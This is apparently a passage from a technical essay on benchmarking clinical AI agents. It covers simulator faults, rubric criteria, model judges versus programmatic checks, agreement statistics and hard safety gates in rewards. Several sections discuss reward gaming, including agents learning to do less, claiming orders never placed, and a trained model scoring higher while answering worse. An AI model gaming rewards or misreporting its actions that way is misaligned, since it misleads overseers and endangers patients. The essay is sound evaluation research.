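Dent attributes GPT-5.4's low early score mainly to faults in the transfer tool and to missing identifiers in the records. GPT-5.4 used the parameter names exactly as they appeared in the tool descriptions, so its calls failed when the descriptions were wrong. Claude read the error messages and adapted. The early scores therefore partly measured how well each model coped with broken software. That skill is useful in a hospital, but developers should test it with deliberate faults, as Zhan and colleagues did, so that it is not mistaken for a difference in medical ability.

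This explanation is plausible but untested, because Dent did not measure the effect of each repair separately. Reintroducing the old faults one at a time seemed more likely to create new errors than to settle the question. Re-marking old attempts partly answers it, because this changed only the grader and made nearly all the affected verdicts harsher. Stricter marking may therefore explain some of Claude's fall, and working tools probably explain most of GPT-5.4's rise.

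### Repeatability against realism

A developer comparing two models wants to test both on the same patient. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) largely ensure this by freezing a real record at one moment and preparing the patient's answers in advance, so every model that asks about a symptom gets the same reply. A static environment also makes faults easier to trace, since fewer things can differ between runs.

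Changing patients make comparisons noisier. Yuan and colleagues ran each version of their agent once per shift. The modified agent beat the original by 0.71 points on one shift and lost by 0.12 on another, but with single runs it is impossible to tell how much of that difference was due to chance. Meincke and colleagues ran each case 60 times, which reduces the effect of chance, but they had only four cases.

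A simulated patient's condition can change over time in a repeatable way. A fixed program could make every untreated patient worse after 40 minutes in exactly the same way, and Dent plans to add patients whose condition depends on elapsed time and the agent's actions. Such a program can respond only to treatments its author foresaw, whereas GPT-4.1 can respond to anything but may respond incorrectly.

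The right balance between static and changing patients depends on what the benchmark is meant to show about the agent. If the agent drafts potassium orders for stable patients, a static record with deliberate tool failures covers many of the likely errors. If it starts emergency treatment on its own, a static patient leaves out the harm of waiting, so the developer needs simulated patients who deteriorate and enough runs to average out chance. In either case, it makes sense to start with the static version, because software faults are easier to find there.

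### Checks before trusting a score

A developer can catch most faults like HealthCraft's without a full evaluation:

1. Carry out a correct solution to each task by hand and confirm that it meets every criterion. If it misses one, either the software is faulty or the criterion is too narrow.
2. Run one agent that does nothing and another that orders everything. The first should fail every task that needs an action, and the second every task that calls for restraint.
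3. Call each tool exactly as its description instructs, then look in the record for the change.
4. Count the patients, conditions and links at the start of every attempt, and stop the run if any are missing.
5. Save the exact text that the model receives and read a sample of it for repeated or missing passages.
6. Sort failed tool calls by cause before comparing models. Even after the six repairs, HealthCraft rejected correct orders for blood products. This blocked GPT-5.4 in one attempt, but in another attempt at the same task GPT-5.4 had left out a required field. The log contained errors both times, and only one was the simulator's fault.
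7. After a repair, re-mark the old attempts with the new grader, then run the agents again. The re-marking isolates the effect of the grader, and the new runs add the effect of the tools.
8. If the patient can change, simulate no treatment, prompt treatment, late treatment and a harmful drug, several times each. Show the vital signs to clinicians who don't know which is which, and ask them what happened to the patient.

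## Writing yes-or-no criteria and grading them

Once the simulator works, the developer has to decide what counts as doing a task well. Liu and colleagues grade each of the 100 PhysicianBench tasks on five to nine criteria, which they call checkpoints, for a total of 670. The task about the patient whose body makes too little cortisol has six. She is 69 and takes 15 milligrams of hydrocortisone a day as a replacement, but she feels worse and her blood pressure is unstable.

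Her treatment depends on the cause. In the primary form of the condition, the adrenal glands fail, and patients usually also lack aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt balance. In the secondary form, the glands no longer get the signal to make cortisol, but they still make aldosterone. Fludrocortisone, a drug that replaces aldosterone, helps in the primary form. In the secondary form it is unnecessary and can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. She has the secondary form, which her doctors attribute to steroid eye drops and opioids.

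| What the agent must do | Category | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve her details, the cause, the current dose, hormone results, blood pressure and heart rate | Data retrieval | Program and language model together |
| Recognise that 15 mg is at the low end of the usual 15–25 mg, link this to her symptoms and identify the secondary form | Clinical reasoning | Model judge |
| Propose specific new morning and evening doses, with reasons that fit this patient | Clinical reasoning | Model judge |
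| Create a referral to a heart specialist | Action execution | State check |
| Write down what to do if she does not improve | Clinical reasoning | Model judge |
| Cover every required element in the plan and avoid unsafe advice, such as fludrocortisone | Documentation | Model judge |

Claude Opus 4.6 met two of the six criteria. It made 44 tool calls and retrieved a note that described the condition as secondary, but it diagnosed the primary form because of one high hormone result and recommended fludrocortisone. Liu and colleagues list errors in retrieval, diagnosis, referral and documentation, so the two criteria the model met were presumably the new dose and the backup plan.

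### What a program can check and what needs a judge

A state check is a fixed program that inspects the record or the log of tool calls. It suits the referral because a referral either exists in the record or does not. The program looks only for entries created after the task began, so an old referral earns no credit. For a prescription, it also compares the drug, dose and frequency with the expected values. It gives the same result every time, and confident claims in the agent's note do not affect that result.

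But a state check can't show why an order is missing. Liu and colleagues report that Claude named an urgent referral in its plan but never placed it, which they treat as a failure to act on a decision. However, the plan they reproduce recommends the referral only if the patient's blood pressure remains poorly controlled after four to six weeks, so Claude may have decided to wait. Waiting may have been wrong for this patient, but it is a different error from forgetting to place an order, and the check gives the same result for both.

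The HealthCraft fault that blocked valid orders for blood products caused a similar problem. The model judge correctly credited agents with trying to place the orders, while a simple search for completed orders would have failed them. Dent first changed the program to count any rejected order as an attempt, but this also credited GPT-5.4 for the order in which it had left out a required field. The final version counts a rejected order only if a simulator fault caused the rejection. Whoever writes such a criterion has to record why it needs the exception.

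Some criteria concern a number that the agent reports in free text, such as a stroke risk score for people with an irregular heartbeat. For these, Liu and colleagues use a program to calculate the correct score from the record and a language model to find the score in the agent's note. The program then compares the two. The language model only has to read the note, so there is less for it to get wrong.

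A simple program can't decide whether the reasons for a new hydrocortisone dose fit this patient, so the benchmark needs a model judge, which is a language model that reads the trajectory and gives a verdict. In PhysicianBench, the judge is given the required facts with their correct values, the steps to check, and the conditions for a pass, a partial pass or a fail. It can recognise a good answer in unfamiliar wording, but it can also accept an agent's claim about something that never happened, or miss a gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls the second problem omission blindness, meaning that judges confirm what a clinical note contains more reliably than they notice what is missing.

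### Writing criteria that separate good work from bad

The last criterion in the adrenal task bundles at least seven elements, including the backup plan, which also has its own criterion. An agent that omits the backup plan fails twice, once under clinical reasoning and once under documentation. When the judge fails the bundle, the developer can't tell which element was missing. Separate criteria would be easier to interpret, but each one gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly failed 3% of good elements, independently, a perfect plan would fail at least one of seven criteria 19% of the time (1 − 0.97⁷).

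Treatment plans are especially hard to turn into criteria. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into entries in the patient's record. The clinicians found changes to medication, follow-up visits and scans difficult to capture, and one said that the rubrics tended to be too generic for particular situations. Almost any plan would meet the criterion "arranges appropriate follow-up", but a plan that sensibly set the follow-up at three weeks would fail "arranges follow-up in two weeks".

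The clinicians picked the best and worst of several notes, then wrote criteria that scored the best note above the worst. When the notes were nearly equal, one clinician felt pushed to find "a distinction without a difference". A rubric written this way can separate two systems without measuring anything important to a patient. The clinicians reported a median of 18 minutes per case, and the work took 919 hours in total, including training. Several team members work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, but that gives them little reason to exaggerate how hard the work was.

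### Every criterion or a share of the points

An agent passes a PhysicianBench task only if it meets every criterion. This is reasonable when each step is essential, since a correct diagnosis does not help a patient who never gets the drug. But an agent that forgot one detail gets the same result as one that got everything wrong.

HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, uses points instead. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not contain. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. To illustrate with invented weights, suppose the six adrenal criteria were worth 4, 8, 6, 4, 4 and 4 points, in the order of the table, with a further 10 points off for starting fludrocortisone.

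| Attempt | Points out of 30 | Score | All-or-nothing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits only the backup plan, and so also fails the last criterion | 22 | 73% | Fail |
| Does everything else well but starts fludrocortisone | 16 | 53% | Fail |
| Harmless, but lacks a new dose, a referral and a backup plan | 12 | 40% | Fail |
| Claude's attempt | 0 | 0% | Fail |

Grading by points distinguishes four attempts that the all-or-nothing rule scores the same, which helps developers track gradual improvement. But it also ranks a harmful plan above a harmless one, because points earned elsewhere offset the dangerous drug. HealthCraft prevents this by giving zero to any attempt that violates a safety-critical criterion.

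*HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to questions clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work, such as advice on a patient's care or help with a document. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three rounds. The team chose hard cases. Examples that were difficult for recent OpenAI models are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as in the original pool of 15,079, and in about a third of the benchmark's examples, physicians were trying to make the model fail. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models on hard questions but do not estimate how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use.

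### What a "reasoning failure" is

Averaged over the 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested, clinical reasoning accounted for 50.4% of the failed criteria, action execution for 18.8%, documentation for 18.4% and data retrieval for 12.4%. The reasoning share ranged from 42.5% for GPT-5.5 to 58.3% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is interpreting clinical information rather than using the tools.

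The percentages alone do not support that conclusion, because each failure takes the category of its criterion, regardless of its cause. Three of the six adrenal criteria are in the reasoning category, so an agent that failed criteria at random would have half of its failures there. A better comparison would be between agents' failure rates on reasoning criteria and on retrieval or action criteria.

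GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. In most of their reasoning failures, the agent was on the right track but left out something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Claude's mistaken diagnosis in the adrenal task is therefore unusual. Liu and colleagues judge that the two models reason about equally well and that GPT-5.5 does so more consistently.

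An omission can still harm the patient. A nurse can't give a drug without a dose, and a patient who gets worse at home needs to know when to call. But a missing sentence is weak evidence that the agent could not work out the answer. The agent may never have considered the point, may have considered it but not written it down, or may have thought it too obvious to mention. After the attempt, a developer could ask the agent what it would do if the patient did not improve. A good answer would suggest that the agent had the knowledge but did not use it unprompted, while a bad one would point to a gap in its medical ability. These problems call for different remedies, so it makes sense to report wrong conclusions and missing details separately.

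Physicians also disagree about this kind of omission. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with rubrics for medical answers, had two groups of physicians grade the same replies. Many of the disputed replies were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care, a limit on a drug or a plan for follow-up. A second physician might have accepted some of the plans counted as reasoning failures in PhysicianBench.

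An agent can also reason badly and still pass. In *ART*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 600 tasks such as finding a patient's average blood sugar over the last 24 hours. The grader accepted an answer only if it matched the value calculated from the record. Mantravadi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can reach the right value through flawed steps, for instance by using the wrong time window but happening to retrieve the right readings.

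If all of a patient's readings are from the last day, an agent that ignores the time limit gets the same average as one that applies it. Adding a very high reading from 25 hours ago would make their averages differ. A developer can often learn more from a final answer, without grading every step, by choosing data for which the likely mistakes produce different results.

Exact matching also relies on a correct answer key. Mantravadi and colleagues report that agents wrongly classed potassium values of 2.0 to 2.2 mg/dL as "not low" in nine tasks. American laboratories do not normally report potassium in mg/dL, and the same values would be normal for magnesium. Either the description or the key appears to be wrong. If the key is wrong, the agents lost marks for correct answers.

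### When several plans are acceptable

A single correct answer works for an average blood sugar but less well for many treatment decisions. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) takes its examples from cancer care. One is a 63-year-old man whose lung cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes but could probably be removed surgically. Some specialists would give him drugs and then operate, while others would combine chemotherapy with radiotherapy, without surgery. They can agree on all the facts and still weigh the side effects, the evidence and the patient's wishes differently.

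Two studies that Zhou and colleagues cite measured how often this happens. Reviewers twice assessed the same cases from an American study of targeted cancer drugs, and the recommendations agreed fully or partly in 79% of cases and conflicted in 21%. In Japan, 12 tumour boards (teams of specialists who choose treatments together) each assessed the same 50 invented cases. Their recommendations matched an expert consensus in 62% of cases on average, and less often where the evidence for a treatment was weak.

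If a benchmark used the Japanese consensus as its only correct answer, the average tumour board would score 62%. An agent with the same score might be as good as a tumour board, or it might be making serious errors in the other 38% of cases, and the score wouldn't show which. Zhou and colleagues point out that the studies don't establish that every departure from the consensus was sound. Both studies concern treatments matched to a tumour's genetic changes, where the evidence is often limited, so doctors would probably disagree much less about replacing potassium.

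Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues recommend that panels of experts set the acceptable ranges, drawing on guidelines and on how doctors handle such cases. The adrenal task already allows some variation, since it requires a specific new dose with reasons but doesn't dictate what the dose must be.

Ranges need care when one choice affects another. Suppose a patient could take either of two blood thinners, warfarin, which requires regular clotting tests, or apixaban, whose dose depends partly on how well the kidneys work. Let W and A stand for prescribing each drug, and C and K for ordering the clotting test and the kidney test. The grader should accept

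(W ∧ C) ∨ (A ∧ K)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". If the developer writes one criterion for the drug and another for the test, the grader accepts (W ∨ A) ∧ (C ∨ K) instead. An agent could then pass by prescribing warfarin and checking only the kidneys, a combination that neither plan contains and that could lead to serious bleeding.

The panels also cost money, and someone has to update the ranges when practice changes. A very wide range lets poor plans pass, while a narrow one again accepts little more than a single answer. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also warn that developers may end up with agents that score well without giving better care.

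Zhou and colleagues suggest grading the explanation as well as the decision. In their rubric, clinicians give 0, 1 or 2 points for each of six things: noticing missing information, using evidence, comparing reasonable options, weighing risks and benefits, considering the patient's wishes, and respecting safety limits. The total counts only if the answer contains no unsafe recommendation or invented evidence. An answer to the lung cancer case that listed several drugs as equally good would lose points even if one of them matched the reference.

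This rewards some of what a list of actions leaves out, but Zhou and colleagues, some of whom are affiliated with the AI company Baichuan, present it as a preliminary proposal. A model can also write a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision, so they recommend checking its sources and changing details of the case to see whether the recommendation changes as it should. For example, if the case were changed so that the lung cancer patient's heart was too weak for an operation, an agent that still recommended surgery for the same reasons would not have used that information.

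A third approach is to write general criteria that apply to every case. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report in *PatientAgentBench* that only 14% of HealthBench's criteria can be reused in another conversation. Their benchmark, developed at Amazon, applies the same 102 criteria to every conversation and tests agents that talk to patients and book appointments or request prescriptions for them. The paper illustrates the aim with two hypothetical agents that make equally correct tool calls. One books an appointment without asking how bad the symptoms are, while the other asks, notices a risk from the patient's medicines and arranges an urgent call. A judge can use general criteria to tell these agents apart without an answer key for each case. However, the judge must then decide what good care would have been, so the evaluation depends more on the judge's medical ability.

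### How often graders agree

Model judges are checked against physicians, who often disagree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. Usually two physicians graded each item, and they disagreed on 22.5% of items. HealthBench's developers found agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians and a similar range between physicians and the model judge (then GPT-4.1), so by this measure the judge was about as good as another physician.

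Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of items when the conversation lacked information or had unclear wording, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when medicine itself had no clear answer. The last figure need not contradict the studies of cancer specialists, because the tasks were different. Two doctors who would choose different treatments can still agree on whether a reply mentions the risks of both. Better-specified cases should reduce disagreement, but only a little, because missing information and unclear wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

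Dent tested HealthCraft's model judge against the log of tool calls. The judge, which always comes from a different company than the agent, decides 63.5% of the benchmark's criteria. Dent picked 44 of these that a program could also check, such as whether the agent had ordered a particular drug. Two models had attempted each task three times, which gave 264 verdicts to compare. The judge and the program agreed on 201 of them, or 76.1%. Dent's percentages imply the following counts:

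| | Program: met | Program: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 162 | 48 | 210 |
| Judge: not met | 15 | 39 | 54 |
| Total | 177 | 87 | 264 |

In 46 of the 63 disagreements, the judge credited the agent with an action for which the log contained no successful tool call. Five of the 46 concerned safety-critical criteria. Dent calls any such case a hallucination by the judge, so some of the 46 may be orders that the agent tried and failed to place. Either way, the simulated patient did not get what the judge had credited. The program found a criterion unmet 87 times, and in 48 of those cases (55%) the judge marked it as met.

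An agreement of 76.1% sounds better than that, partly because two graders who mostly answer "met" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned verdicts at random but kept its own share of "met". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The judge answered "met" 79.5% of the time and the program 67.0%. By chance, both would answer "met" in about 53% of cases and "not met" in about 7%, so pₑ is about 0.60. Kappa is then (0.761 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601), or about 0.40, in line with the 0.402 that Dent reports.

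Kappa can be very low when nearly everything passes, even if graders usually agree. Suppose two graders each mark 95 of 100 criteria as met and agree on 92. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. If each had marked 50 as met, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. In a separate check of the judge in HealthCraft, agreement was highest in the longest trajectories, at 92.0%, but kappa was only 0.306. In medium-length trajectories, agreement was 72.9% and kappa was 0.542. There were only 25 long cases.

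*MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, uses a measure called AC1 because kappa is unstable when verdicts are this lopsided. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and is 0.91 for the invented example with 95 passes and 0.61 for the counts from Dent's audit. But the low kappa in the invented example also reflected a real problem, since the two graders each found five unmet criteria and agreed on only one. If the benchmark is meant to catch failures, that disagreement matters more than the 91 passes they agreed on.

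Dent argues that a kappa of 0.80 is the wrong target for this audit because the high pass rate and the judge's own errors both lowered kappa. This is a good reason not to mark the program down for disagreeing with a faulty judge, but it doesn't excuse the judge for missing more than half of the failures. The 44 criteria were suited to a program, so the judge may do better or worse on criteria about reasoning. Dent recommends using the program for ten of the 44, where it always agreed with the judge, and waiting for physicians to review another 26. The judge would continue to grade the remaining eight because the program may have been wrong on those.

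Dent also reports a kappa of 0.553 for the judge but describes it in two ways. The main text refers to 100 trajectories with two sets of grades, while an appendix refers to 100 criteria that the judge graded three times each, agreeing with itself 77.0% of the time. If the appendix is right, the kappa measures only consistency, so a judge that credited the same missing order every time would get a perfect score.

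An AI judge's agreement with people on one kind of criterion does not carry over well to another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people when checking medical concepts (kappa 0.78) but much less when the concepts had been altered (kappa 0.24). *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges in which even the best judge matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria, and pooling the judges' verdicts helped little. The paper therefore recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

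Written definitions probably help graders agree. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two models from the same family rated the severity of 171 errors without a rubric and reached a kappa of only 0.177. Two models from different families reached 0.662 with a rubric. Because the model pairs also differed, the rubric may not explain the whole gain.

A lenient measure of agreement can also hide a poor judge. Vatanparvar and colleagues reported 79% to 93% "adjacent" agreement between their panel of model judges and clinicians on a five-point scale. Adjacent agreement normally counts scores one point apart as a match, so these percentages are much easier to reach than the same percentages on yes-or-no verdicts.

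A judge that always answered "met", without reading anything, would match 77.0% of the physicians' verdicts in the data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, therefore looked separately at the criteria that physicians had marked as not met. It compared five judges on 6,853 HealthBench items and found that more capable models were not necessarily better judges. The largest open models were too generous, while GPT-5 was too strict and marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than physicians did.

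To test a judge, a developer can deliberately create attempts that fail certain criteria. An agent that does nothing provides easy cases. For a harder case, the developer can take a good attempt at the adrenal task and delete the tool call that created the referral, but keep the sentence in the note saying the patient has been referred.

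## Scoring with a hard safety gate

HealthCraft uses a hard safety gate, which gives an attempt a score of zero if it fails any safety-critical criterion. Any other attempt scores the share of criteria it meets. Dent marked 515 of the benchmark's 2,255 criteria as safety-critical, an average of between two and three per task.

In symbols, let C be the set of criteria for a task and S the safety-critical ones among them. For a trajectory τ, sat(c, τ) is 1 if the agent met criterion c and 0 if it did not. The reward is then

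r(τ) = 0, if sat(c, τ) = 0 for any c in S

r(τ) = (1/|C|) × Σ sat(c, τ), summed over every c in C, otherwise

Suppose a task has 11 criteria and the agent meets ten. If the missed criterion concerns the wording of a discharge letter, the agent scores 10/11, or 0.91. If the agent missed it by ordering a blood thinner while an aortic dissection was still possible, it scores 0. Dent reports that the tested models routinely met ten of 11 criteria and scored 0.

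The gate affects only this reward. A pass requires every criterion, as in PhysicianBench, so neither of these attempts would pass.

### The case for a gate

Dent argues that in emergency medicine, otherwise competent work cannot make up for a lethal error. Adding up points allows this, as in the invented scores for the adrenal task. A larger penalty for the dangerous drug would help, but someone would have to choose its size, and a long enough list of easy criteria could still outweigh it. With a gate, good documentation cannot offset the drug.

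A gate also exposes dangerous mistakes that an average would hide. Most HealthCraft tasks require the agent to act, so Dent added ten restraint tasks, in which the right course is to withhold a test, a drug or an admission. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each attempted every restraint task three times. The tasks have 82 criteria, which gave 492 checks, and the agents passed 457 of them (92.9%).

One patient has alcoholic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can follow heavy drinking and too little food. It resembles a diabetic emergency that doctors treat with insulin, but this patient's blood sugar is normal, and insulin could push it dangerously low. The agents started insulin in four of six attempts. Another patient has low blood sugar that causes trouble speaking, which looks like a stroke. In two of six attempts, the agents ordered a clot-dissolving drug before correcting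 the blood sugar, which risked serious bleeding with no clot to treat.

Someone who saw only the 92.9% would not guess that the agents made a potentially fatal mistake in two-thirds of the attempts at one task. If the criterion against insulin is safety-critical, the gate gives those four attempts a score of zero, however well the agents did on the other criteria.

The rule is also easy to audit, because a clinician can look up which criterion set a score to zero and judge whether it should have. A weighted total is harder to question because it depends on many small judgements. Dent gives weights to six aspects of care, including 20% for safety, but uses them only to analyse failures. Using them in the reward would bring back the trade-off the gate is meant to prevent.

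However, the gate applies to each attempt separately, so averaging across attempts can still hide a safety failure. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 in 999 attempts and gives a lethal drug in one more. The gate sets that attempt's score to zero, but the average over all 1,000 falls only from 0.9 to 0.8991. Developers therefore need to report how often the agent breaches the gate as well as its average reward. In HealthCraft's main test, Claude Opus 4.6 breached the gate in 27.5% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 34.0%.

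These rates also help explain the average rewards, which were 0.634 for Claude and 0.546 for GPT-5.4. In attempts that cleared the gate, Claude met about 87% of the criteria and GPT-5.4 about 83%, calculated by dividing each model's average reward by the share of its attempts that cleared the gate. Attempts that scored zero account for about three-quarters of the reward each model missed.

### How gates compound

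An agent must clear every gate in a task to score anything. If it clears each gate 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will clear two gates about 90% of the time and ten gates about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To clear all ten 95% of the time, it would have to clear each one about 99.5% of the time. In practice, the success rate would fall less as gates are added, because errors often occur together. For example, an agent that misreads the diagnosis may fail several criteria at once.

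This is a fair result if every gate protects the patient from serious harm. A patient who goes through ten steps, each with a 5% chance of a dangerous error, has about a 40% chance of at least one. But if some of the gates concern paperwork, a low score can make an agent look dangerous when it has only left out a form. Scores on tasks with different numbers of gates are also hard to compare.

HealthCraft has 33 multi-step workflows, in which the agent may have to treat a patient, arrange a transfer and complete the documents. Claude passed 1.0% of its attempts, and GPT-5.4 passed none. Dent attributes the low pass rates to the number of safety-critical points, which include checks before a transfer, verifying the insurer's approval and acknowledging the duties under EMTALA. An agent could therefore arrange a safe transfer and still score zero because it did not mention EMTALA.

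The gates can explain the low rewards on these tasks but not the low pass rates, because an agent has to meet every criterion to pass. The pass rates would be the same if Dent removed all the safety-critical labels. On the tasks where the agents collapsed, they met only about 40% to 60% of the criteria, so they usually missed much more than one acknowledgement. Moving the paperwork out of the gate would make the rewards more informative, but most of these attempts would still fail.

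The reported counts are also not quite consistent. Three attempts at each of 33 tasks make 99 attempts, so a pass rate of 1.0% means Claude passed once. That should leave 32 tasks that neither model ever passed, but Dent reports 21. The 21 may be a count of something else, such as tasks on which no attempt cleared the gate.

A developer can reduce the problem by asking clinicians whether failing a particular criterion could, by itself, seriously injure the patient. If it could not, meeting the criterion should earn ordinary credit. Legal and insurance requirements could have a separate score, since a hospital needs to know whether the agent meets them.

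### A missed form and a fatal drug

HealthCraft's gate doesn't account for the severity of a breach. An agent that fails to verify an insurer's approval gets the same zero as one that gives a fatal drug. Suppose two agents each breach the gate in 10 of 100 attempts, one always by skipping the insurance check and the other always by giving a fatal drug. They would have the same breach rate and possibly the same average reward, but no hospital would consider them equally safe. Reporting breaches by severity would show the difference.

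The gate also gives the agent no reason to avoid a second breach after the first. If an agent wrongly orders a blood thinner, its reward is already zero, so a second dangerous order can't lower it further. Cancelling the first order and calling a doctor won't raise the reward if the criterion forbids ever having placed that order. Yet the patient's survival could depend on how the agent responds to its mistake. This weakness matters most in training, where the reward changes the agent's behaviour, but it also means evaluators can't tell from the score whether the agent tried to repair the damage.

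Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, avoid this by subtracting a penalty for each safety violation. In slightly simplified form, their reward for a medical answer is

r = min(P + αE, 1 + β) − λV

where P is a score from 0 to 1 for meeting the main criteria, E is the number of bonus criteria met, and V is the number of safety violations. The constant α sets the value of each bonus, and β limits how far bonuses can raise the reward above 1. The penalty λ must be at least 1 + β, the highest reward a safe answer can earn. If β is 0.2 and λ is 1.5, a safe but useless answer scores 0, an otherwise perfect answer with one violation scores −0.3, and the same answer with two violations scores −1.8.

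Under this rule, good work can't make up for a violation, which is the main advantage of a gate, and a second violation lowers the score as much as the first. The rule still treats all violations as equally serious, although a developer could give each type its own penalty. *Doctor-R1* (2025), which trains an agent to question patients, also uses large penalties for unsafe advice. *RUBAS* (2026) is more lenient. In its training method for safer agents, violating a strict criterion lowers the score only for the aspect of behaviour that criterion covers, so good marks on other aspects can offset the violation.

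### Why an agent would still gamble

An agent that tries to maximise its average reward may still take large risks under a hard gate. Suppose a risky plan has a 70% chance of scoring 0.9 and a 30% chance of breaching the gate and scoring 0, while a cautious plan always scores 0.5. The risky plan averages 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the agent would choose it. The cautious plan has the higher average only when the chance of a breach is above about 44%, since 0.56 × 0.9 is about 0.5.

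If the cautious plan scored 0.85 instead, the agent would accept a risk of only about 6%. The risk it accepts therefore depends on how many marks the rubric gives the cautious plan, and is the same whether a breach would mean a missing form or a death.

A developer could instead limit the probability of harm directly. The agent would then maximise the share of criteria it meets, subject to

P(breach) ≤ ε

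where ε is the highest acceptable risk. With a limit of 1%, the agent has to choose the cautious plan in both examples, however many marks the risky one offers. Clinicians can set a low limit for fatal errors and a higher one for minor ones. Choosing the limit still requires weighing the possible harms and benefits, but the number of marks in the rubric no longer decides it by accident.

Dent compares the gate to a constrained Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent acts step by step to maximise its reward while keeping quantities such as the expected number of safety violations below set limits. The comparison is misleading because HealthCraft's gate sets no such limit. It sharply reduces the reward when a breach occurs, but the agent can still decide the risk is worth taking.

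*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does state limits separately. In each of its 2,428 general practice cases, the agent has to decide whether to treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. The benchmark counts both missed and unnecessary referrals as safety failures, so an agent can't appear safe by referring everyone. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 70.0%, but missed 67.2% of the necessary referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed 40.3%, but wrongly referred 71.8% of the patients it should have treated.

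Training may not enforce a stated limit. Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which originally missed 89.6% of necessary referrals. Ordinary training on a single reward reduced this to 83.6%, and a method designed for constraints reduced it to 82.1%. The two methods differed by only three patients out of 201, which could easily be chance. The constrained method also turned the limits into adjustable penalties and capped the safety penalty to keep training stable, so the experiment did not test a strictly enforced limit.

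Even an enforced limit can allow too much harm if it applies only on average. An agent with a 1% breach rate could be harming 20% of patients in a group that makes up 5% of the total, and nobody else. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) also warns that a limit on expected harm may not be enough when a rare violation is severe. It suggests that hospitals may need safeguards on individual actions and clinicians with the authority to intervene. For example, prescribing software could hold every order for a clot-dissolving drug until a doctor confirms it, which would protect the patient whatever reward the agent had learned to pursue.

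### Using the score for training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and developers adjust it to make high-reward attempts more likely. HealthCraft's software can supply the rewards, but Dent warns that the score is not safe to use for training without further work, because of the results on the restraint tasks. Current models already avoid most of the forbidden actions, so they meet a criterion like "did not order a head scan after a minor injury" almost by default. The pass rate on these tasks' criteria was 92.9%, whereas Dent had expected about 65%. Training on such criteria might teach a model to recognise particular forbidden actions without improving its judgement in other cases.

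The high pass rate alone does not show that this danger exists. Many developers train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from the differences between their rewards. If every attempt meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to each reward, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

A greater risk is that the agent learns to do less. An agent that does nothing meets every "did not order" criterion, and it also passes the gate if all the safety-critical criteria take that form. The restraint tasks partly guard against this because they also require some actions. The agents met 89.9% of the criteria that required an action and 96.2% of those that forbade one. Another risk is that the grader credits orders missing from the log, which would reward an agent for claiming to have placed them.

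Adding up points instead has serious problems of its own. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes small models trained to answer medical questions, with a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. During training, one model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that advice on where to seek care not be buried in the text.

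The paper's explanation is that easy criteria earned as much credit as difficult ones, so a reminder to drink fluids could count as much as a correct decision about urgency. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only for complete groups, the physician-based score ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0. Rewording the groups and adding conditions that cancelled a group's credit raised it to 36.8. That is still well below the untrained model's score, and another language model, not physicians, graded the answers. The result is nonetheless good evidence that the scoring rule can make a model worse even when the criteria are sensible.

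Gates prevent this kind of compensation, but they can leave a model with nothing to learn from. If an agent passes HealthCraft's gate in 5% of its attempts, all eight attempts in a group will score zero 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and GRPO then has no differences in score to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that a gate stopped a model from earning points for good habits while its answers got worse. It also warns that a gate fails when almost no attempts pass it. Its remedies include training on worked examples first, giving partial credit and starting with easier tasks.

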